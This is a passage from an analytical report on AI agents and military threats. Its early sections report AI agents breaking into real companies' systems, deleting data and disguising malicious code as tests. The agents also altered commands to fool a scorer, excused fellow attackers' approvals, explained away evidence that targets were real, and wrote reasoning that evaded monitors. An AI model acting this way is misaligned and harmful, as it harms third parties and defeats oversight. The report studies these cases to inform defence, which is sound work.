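The first models that Hugging Face tried refused to examine the attack, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen passwords to an outside company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

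METR's own experience shows a danger in this kind of help. METR gave most of the work of reading more than a thousand very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors and tended to reflect the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. A reviewing agent suggested that this might be less worrying because the attacker had approval, but the approval came from the other attackers. As with the Patriot units in Iraq, the second check had the same weakness as the first.

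The records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another. METR found only small trials of this technique, meant for the automatic scorer rather than for people, but it could have missed subtler cases. Anyone supervising agents needs a log that the agents cannot alter.

### Real targets mistaken for a simulation

The break-in prompted other developers to search their own records. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. By September it had found a fourth case. In all four, the agent worked alone, and the testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the agent could reach the internet.

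| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | Kept writing that its surroundings were simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
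| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Decided that it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July Anthropic had described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the network was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the model shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to judge the network real.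 Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, but found no attempt at concealment.

The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic also regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The same caution applies to METR's account of motives, which had no comparable experiments to support it.

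These cases are directly relevant to context-aware AI. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its situation was not what the testers had described, but it explained that evidence away. Its written reasoning was so persuasive that one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads such reasoning, would have missed the incident. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better when Anthropic tried them on the same material.

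An average failure rate can also hide much higher rates under particular conditions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six runs that attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. But when researchers recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A buyer who tested only ordinary situations would probably see no failures.

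Other developers had similar cases. Meta reported that a model had hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the British government's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

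### A hardened network with nobody on guard

In December the same institute published results from testing newer models against a simulated target. Its hardest test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, following good security practice and adding no deliberate vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the July attack, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

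Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even that rate would be alarming, but the conditions favoured the attacker. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

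For a defender, the test's most important limitation is probably the lack of a security team. An attacker that nobody is watching doesn't have to avoid detection, whereas the agents at Hugging Face did set off alarms. But alarms help only if somebody responds before the attacker has finished, and a five-hour attack could start and finish overnight. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to reassess their resilience now. The institute could learn more by repeating the test with the setup error corrected and a team defending the network.

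### How far this carries over to war

None of these agents was a weapon. Their developers had given them hacking tasks, removed safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, let some of them work for days. OpenAI found that its usual product settings could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This helps ordinary users, but an armed force that wanted agents to attack enemy networks would have to remove some of the same safeguards. Military use might therefore resemble the tests more than the product, and the senior review in the US directive would not cover it.

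The difficulty of identifying the attacker is the problem from these incidents that applies most directly to military networks. Three days after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered them, and OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began. States and criminals can use agents too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that people had directed but AI had mostly carried out (Smith, 2025). From inside the victim's network, an attack directed by people may look much the same as one that nobody ordered. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, points out that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, there would have been an international crisis. A government that found an AI agent in a military network might have to respond long before it knew whether anyone had sent it. The same problem divided the players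 in RAND's rogue-AI exercise.

The way a goal spread from one agent to hundreds is relevant to only some drone swarms. The agents persuaded each other in written messages, and they were mostly copies of one model, which may explain why they understood very terse notes. A network that only recognises propane tanks, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones, could not be influenced by such messages. The risk is greater for command software in which many language-model agents plan and assign tasks. Commanders could limit it by restricting which agents may give each other orders and recording every exchange.

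Shutting the agents down was fairly simple once people decided to do it. Hugging Face revoked their access, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model. OpenAI could do this because the agents were running on its own computers. An enemy's agents would run elsewhere, so a defender could only remove them from its network and try to keep them from coming back.

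## Critical analysis of the threat scenarios: plausibility and use

Seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Rebecca Gordon opened her essay *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) with the attack, and wrote that two experimental agents had acted "of their own volition". METR, however, had counted about 700 agents, most of which were trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test. Software that breaks into a server has little in common with a drone that flies at a petrol station, and a defence against one would not stop the other. Combining the two threats makes a more alarming story, but anyone preparing for them must treat them separately.

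### Four questions to ask of a scenario

- *Which components has somebody demonstrated?* Most scenarios need several things to work at once, and a separate demonstration of each does not show that they work together.
- *Who would have a motive?* An attacker needs a reason to prefer this method to a cheaper one. For a machine that nobody sent, the equivalent is something in its training or its task that rewards the behaviour.
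- *What simpler explanation fits?* A drone that shrugs off jamming may be choosing its own target, or it may be trailing a fibre-optic cable.
- *Would the proposed defence help if the scenario were false?* A gun that can hit a self-targeting drone can also hit a piloted one.

A scenario with many components can be unlikely even when each component seems likely to work. If a scenario needs five components and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This calculation assumes the components are independent, which they often aren't. Better image recognition, for example, would help a drone both navigate and pick targets, so the true figure may be higher.

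For the four kinds of threat and a general revolt of machines, the answers in December 2026 are roughly these:

| Scenario | Demonstrated | Motive | Simpler explanation | Does the defence help if the scenario is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that choose their own targets | Yes, at Zaporizhzhia | Attackers who face jamming | A pilot chose the target and software locked on | Yes, guns and interceptors also stop piloted drones |
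| Coordinated swarms | Large raids, yes; coordination between drones in combat, little public evidence | Attackers who want to overwhelm a defence | People timed the launches | Mostly, since any large raid calls for more guns and operators |
| The defender's own systems | Malfunction and misidentification, repeatedly; control by an intruder, much less often | None for a fault; an enemy for a hijack | A known fault that nobody fixed | Yes, independent checks also catch ordinary errors |
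| AI agents that attack networks | Yes, in tests with safeguards removed | States, criminals, or a badly designed test | A person directed the attack | Yes, the same measures stop human intruders |
| General machine revolt | Some parts, such as cooperation between hundreds of agents | Unknown | Separate failures, or a state behind them | Off switches and network security, yes; electromagnetic pulses, no |

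The question about motive is the least reliable for AI agents. Hugging Face asked it in July and got the wrong answer, so the lack of an obvious motive is weak evidence that an attack won't happen.

A machine revolt would require many capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July. No agents are known to have kept a common goal for months while people tried to stop them, or to have taken command of weapons. Governments should take most of the sensible precautions against a revolt anyway, to protect against ordinary hackers.

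### The drone said to have killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a summit in Britain that a drone had turned on its operator in a simulation. According to PolitiFact's summary of his account, the drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a person gave the final order. Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred result, so the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

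The story spread quickly. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the summit, added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to.

As a thought experiment, the drone scenario describes a real problem in machine learning. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of ten sites. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that total to 50, which makes obeying the better option. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the communications tower that relays the vetoes and then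 all ten sites, because nobody thought to penalise destroying the tower.

The story also depends on an odd design in which the drone can fire without permission, so the operator's veto is only advice. If the drone could not fire until it received an order, killing the operator or cutting the link would gain it nothing. But designers have a reason not to require an order, because armies want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the link. A drone built for that has to treat a loss of contact as permission to fire.

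Events in 2026 made the mechanism more credible, but they did not make the story true. OpenAI's agents were also focused on a score when they broke into another company, and some later attacked OpenAI's own network. They had no weapons, and METR did not report that any of them tried to hurt a person.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. One paragraph of the 548-page report produced headlines about the first killer robots. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces that paragraph. The panel wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target, had hunted down retreating convoys. It added that the autonomous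 weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The panel's wording is weaker than the headlines. The "or" leaves open which machines did the hunting, and a weapon that doesn't require a link may still have used one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. A Verge article that Rešlová reprints quotes the panel as reporting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the panel's own text, the casualties in that sentence appear to be Pantsir air defence systems.

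Specialists disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, told The Verge that the panel heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could work that way but nobody knew whether it had. He added that missiles and howitzers in the same battle made it harder to tell which weapons had caused which deaths.

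The people who could have clarified what happened had reasons to deny the claim. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator fully controls every mission. But before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes", as Bode and Watts (2023) point out in a post for the Red Cross. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the claim, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He argued that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, but this does not fully answer the report, which was about Libyan forces.

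*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's own disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether the strike was autonomous. It offers a simpler possibility, that the drones' software locked onto moving objects and tracked them, much as a heat-seeking missile does. A witness on the ground could not have distinguished this from an autonomous strike.

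The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better than that from Libya because the drone had no antenna and investigators could read its code, as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) emphasises. The Libyan evidence includes no such code, so the Zaporizhzhia case shows that such an attack is possible but cannot establish what happened in Libya in 2020. UNIDIR's forecast has been fairly accurate. UNIDIR expected the first users to be actors willing to try unreliable weapons with little concern for bystanders, and Russia tested an experimental drone on a city.

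### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 to coincide with UN talks. In the film, tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them, terrorists get hold of the drones, and mass killings follow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appears at the end to ask viewers to support a ban. The film had more than two million views within weeks and also reached specialists in such weapons, including Kallenborn, who opens a monograph on drone swarms with it.

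Paul Scharre thought it worked well as propaganda and badly as an argument. His reply, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calls the film "very much science fiction". He agreed that engineers could build such drones but disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes. Nine years later they stand roughly like this:

| The film assumes that | By December 2026 |
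|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Russia and Ukraine mass-produce small attack drones, but no state is known to have built them for mass killing |
| No defence is effective | Ukraine stops about 90% of slower long-range drones; tiny drones inside a city would be a different problem |
| Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Some of the key parts are ordinary consumer goods |
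| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Armed groups have attacked with many drones, but not on the film's scale |

Scharre was most dismissive about defence, and suggested that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. Chicken wire may protect one window, but that is little evidence that it could protect a whole city. He conceded that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and the Zaporizhzhia drone supports this point. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that it sells the minicomputer to students and start-ups and can't track it after the sale.

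Russell and three colleagues replied to Scharre in *IEEE Spectrum*. According to extracts in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They argued that an arms race would shift power to armed groups, because treaties and trade restrain states but not those groups. They also said that history contradicts Scharre's view that a ban would fail.

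In his last contribution to *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted more and larger drone attacks by armed groups, with growing autonomy and eventually swarming, but not on a scale that would amount to mass destruction. He was writing shortly after 13 home-made drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria. As Scharre noted, the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react. His forecast of more drones and more autonomy has held up well, although states at war account for much of the growth.

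About three years after the film, a participant in the forum discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and inferred that they were neither easy to build nor very useful. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that the remaining work is mostly integration. Attacking civilians indiscriminately takes less sophisticated software than telling friend from enemy on a battlefield. Choussat accepts that most countries have no motive to build such a weapon, but thinks a weaker state might want one as a deterrent.

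A reader replies in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* that anyone who wants to kill at random already has cheaper and simpler means. This is a strong objection to the film's terrorist scenario, but a weaker one to Choussat's scenario, in which a state would want a threat it could control and confine to one place. Neither argument includes evidence that anyone is building such a weapon.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

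Military scenarios also reach researchers through calls for proposals, which describe a problem and offer money for a solution. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied these calls to see how the Pentagon and academics shape each other's plans. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, selected the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023.

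They used software to help choose what to read. They built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to find programmes that recur each year, and sorted passages into 40 topics by the words they contained. They then closely read three recurring basic research programmes, along with DARPA calls that mention AI. They describe the results as indicative and do not try to measure how common each pattern is.

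In one pattern, which they label "one small problem", a funding call praises a method, admits that it fails under realistic conditions and offers money to fix that. For example, a 2021 call praised the success of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) at chess and Go but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. The treatment of deep learning changed even more. In 2018 a call cited its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. A few years later, calls described its military use as inevitable but still listed many of the same faults.

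Widder and colleagues apply this to human-machine teaming. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has to be fairly autonomous before it can be a teammate, so a plan for teaming is also a plan for more autonomy.
2. People will not rely on such a machine unless they trust it, so the Pentagon funds research on trust. A 2022 DARPA call describes trust as key to the department's "success in adoption of autonomy".
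3. The word "team" reassures critics that people remain in control.
4. That reassurance makes it easier to automate the next step.

The calls provide good evidence for the first two steps. The others are claims about how people react, and calls for research can't show whether officials or the public felt reassured. One of the study's own comparisons even counts against its argument. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera that would recognise suspicious activity by itself, but a similar programme in 2022 had a human analyst working with the machine, apparently because full automation had proved too hard. The military has also funded some of the sharpest criticism of automation, including Hawley's study of Patriot for the US Army Research Laboratory.

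"One small problem" is not peculiar to the military either, since a call for cancer research would probably also praise a treatment and list its shortcomings. The researchers could have checked this against the calls from civilian agencies in their original download. One of their examples also seems to be wrong. They describe DARPA's SAIL-ON programme as a search for machines with social skills, but DARPA's announcement was about coping with novel situations, so they may have mixed up two calls. This removes one example but doesn't affect the general argument much.

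### Seeing everything

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, has a wider objection. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2023), she criticises the promise that enough sensors and software will let commanders see and understand the whole battlefield. Her work with Widder and Gururaja gives an example from the 2010 call, a diagram in which a boy carrying a box walks towards a soldier and the camera is supposed to predict that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in the Palestinian territories the soldier might shoot a boy who approached him in the same way. The meaning of the movements the camera records depends on what the people involved believe about each other.

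More sensors help answer physical questions. In the altitude game, a defender who could see how high the drones were flying stopped 80% of them instead of 60%. Suchman's objection applies more strongly to deciding who is an enemy or what a building is for. The wall around the school in Minab had been visible in satellite images for about ten years, so missing imagery does not explain why the site stayed on the target list. Context-aware AI has the same limit, because it can report that ten drones have turned but may be unable to tell why.

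### The language of a race

Many of the calls point to rivals to justify urgency. A 2019 DARPA call asked for more "lethality" in "an era of eroding dominance". Widder and colleagues respond that American defence spending in 2023 exceeded that of the next ten countries combined. They also cite researchers who think that others have exaggerated China's progress in AI to promote an arms race. Spending is a crude measure of dominance, since cheap drones have done great damage to expensive equipment, but the gap is large enough that the call should have given more support for its claim of "eroding dominance".

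The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts the language of a race into practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also wrote that the United States must build on its lead, whereas the 2019 call was for acceleration because the lead was shrinking. A country in the lead may well have to keep moving when its rivals do, but if more speed is the answer whatever its position, the idea of a race doesn't help anyone decide how much speed is enough.

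Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, sets out what follows from the strategy:

- Suppliers should be able to deliver the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, including rules on testing and certification.
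- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", which leaves no room for the kind of limits that Anthropic wanted.
- Officials report every month on how fast the main projects deploy their systems.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources.

Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy and not a statute, the board's power as described might extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons, though the guide doesn't discuss that. The guide's measures of success concern speed and don't include counts of wrong engagements or false alarms.

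"Speed wins" is true where whoever adapts first benefits, as in the contest between Russian drone makers and the Ukrainian laboratories that study their drones. It applies less well where a mistake harms one's own side, as it did with Patriot, or where operators need months to learn how a system fails. A crew that receives a new model within 30 days of its release will have had little time to try to trick it.

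One of the strategy's seven main projects, Swarm Forge, will develop tactics for fighting both "with and against" drone swarms. Critics could fairly say the threat is being used to justify building the same weapons. But defenders need a realistic attacker to practise against, and the UN draft on autonomous weapons would allow states to keep even prohibited weapons for that purpose. The fourth question is more useful than the word "race" for telling the parts of the strategy apart. Better simulations and shared data would be useful even if no rival were close behind, but waiving a test makes sense only if the delay is more dangerous than the fault the test might find.

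### The case for planning anyway

Planning for a scenario can be sensible even if the scenario is unproven. A hospital rehearses for a train crash without predicting one. Vermeer and colleagues take this approach in their RAND paper on hijacked robots. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and they think robots will do more good than harm in most settings. But they argue that safety has to be part of a robot's design from the start, and that governments should begin building the institutions to manage the risk now, because it will probably be too late once AGI can run highly capable robots. Choussat similarly argues that controls on the spread of weapons work only while few people have the weapons. Ukraine suffered the consequences of not planning ahead when its leaders failed to anticipate jet-powered drones.

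It can be worth paying to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen. Suppose that fitting off switches to delivery robots costs $100 million a year and would prevent a hijacking that would do $200 billion of damage. The switches are worth their cost if the chance of such a hijacking is above 1 in 2,000 a year. If they also prevent $80 million a year in damage from ordinary accidents, their net cost is $20 million, and the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a hijacking precisely enough to tell those two figures apart, so preventing ordinary accidents is the more reliable reason to fit the switches.

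Calculations like this are easy to abuse, because a planner can justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. They also leave out the risks that a precaution creates. For example, a remote off switch would give a hacker a way to stop every robot at once. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, since one planner may fear losing a race and another the accidents that racing causes.

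Planners can also point out that sceptics have been wrong before, and that dismissing such scenarios as science fiction would have left people badly prepared for three recent incidents. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes a truck trailer whose false roof opens to release dozens of attack drones beside an air base, a method Ukraine used against Russia in June 2025. In 2026 a drone that chose its own target killed three civilians, and agents that nobody had ordered to attack broke into a company.

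These cases deserve a lot of weight, but people remember the warnings that came true more easily than the ones that didn't. Scoring the scenarios fairly would require a list of them written in advance, with dates. The cases also only partly resemble the scenarios. In the truck attack, a state targeted military aircraft, and the Zaporizhzhia drone was searching for propane tanks, not faces.

A plausible scenario can also be used to justify proposals that have little to do with it. Besides security standards for robots, Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States might protect its robotics industry and counter China's efforts to dominate the market. Off switches and security standards don't depend on which country dominates the market. Protecting the industry may still be justified, since a hostile supplier could tamper with its products, but an industry that wants protection from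 competitors could use the same argument.

### Campaigners' scenarios and present harm

Campaigners also use frightening scenarios, and the four questions apply equally to these. *Slaughterbots* helped bring a little-known negotiation to the attention of millions of people by showing a weapon that did not exist. Officials who want to buy counter-drone guns and activists who want a treaty can both benefit from making drones look unstoppable.

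Some scenarios also compare the machine with an ideal soldier. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons could be a legal and moral improvement on human soldiers. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a response to Heller, firmly disagrees. It nevertheless credits him with describing people in war as they are, "cognitively and morally flawed", and with showing that a human on the loop does not solve every problem. The crew of the Vincennes illustrates both points. The error rates needed to settle the comparison between self-targeting drones and human soldiers are still missing.

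Others object that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts from people who are dying now. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), which introduces an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes this complaint about the summer's panic over an AI apocalypse. Its examples are the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The Gaza example differs from the first because software that proposes targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon. In a statement quoted by Yildirim, Amnesty International and the digital-rights group Access Now argue that even when such software works properly, its speed and scale may make it impossible to respect the law of war.

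Bode and Watts provide the most detailed evidence on existing weapons. They examined 24 *loitering munitions*, drones that circle over an area until they find a target. Fourteen were designed for use against people, among other targets, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. About two dozen states were producing such weapons by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017. According to the University of Southern Denmark, the report challenges the common assumption that the problems of autonomy lie in the future. Bode and Watts also warn that much of the public information comes from manufacturers, who may exaggerate a weapon's capabilities when selling it and understate them when accused of breaking the law.

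It is unclear whether attention to distant threats reduces attention to present ones. The total amount of attention isn't fixed, and some people who discovered the subject through *Slaughterbots* may have gone on to read about loitering munitions. Researchers could test this by comparing news coverage and parliamentary questions before and after a widely seen warning.

The wording of a treaty is a more concrete concern. Most manufacturers of loitering munitions say that an operator has to authorise each strike. If diplomats model a ban on the film's drones and define them as weapons without an operator, it will not cover most of these munitions, including any that give the operator only a few seconds to accept a target the software has found.
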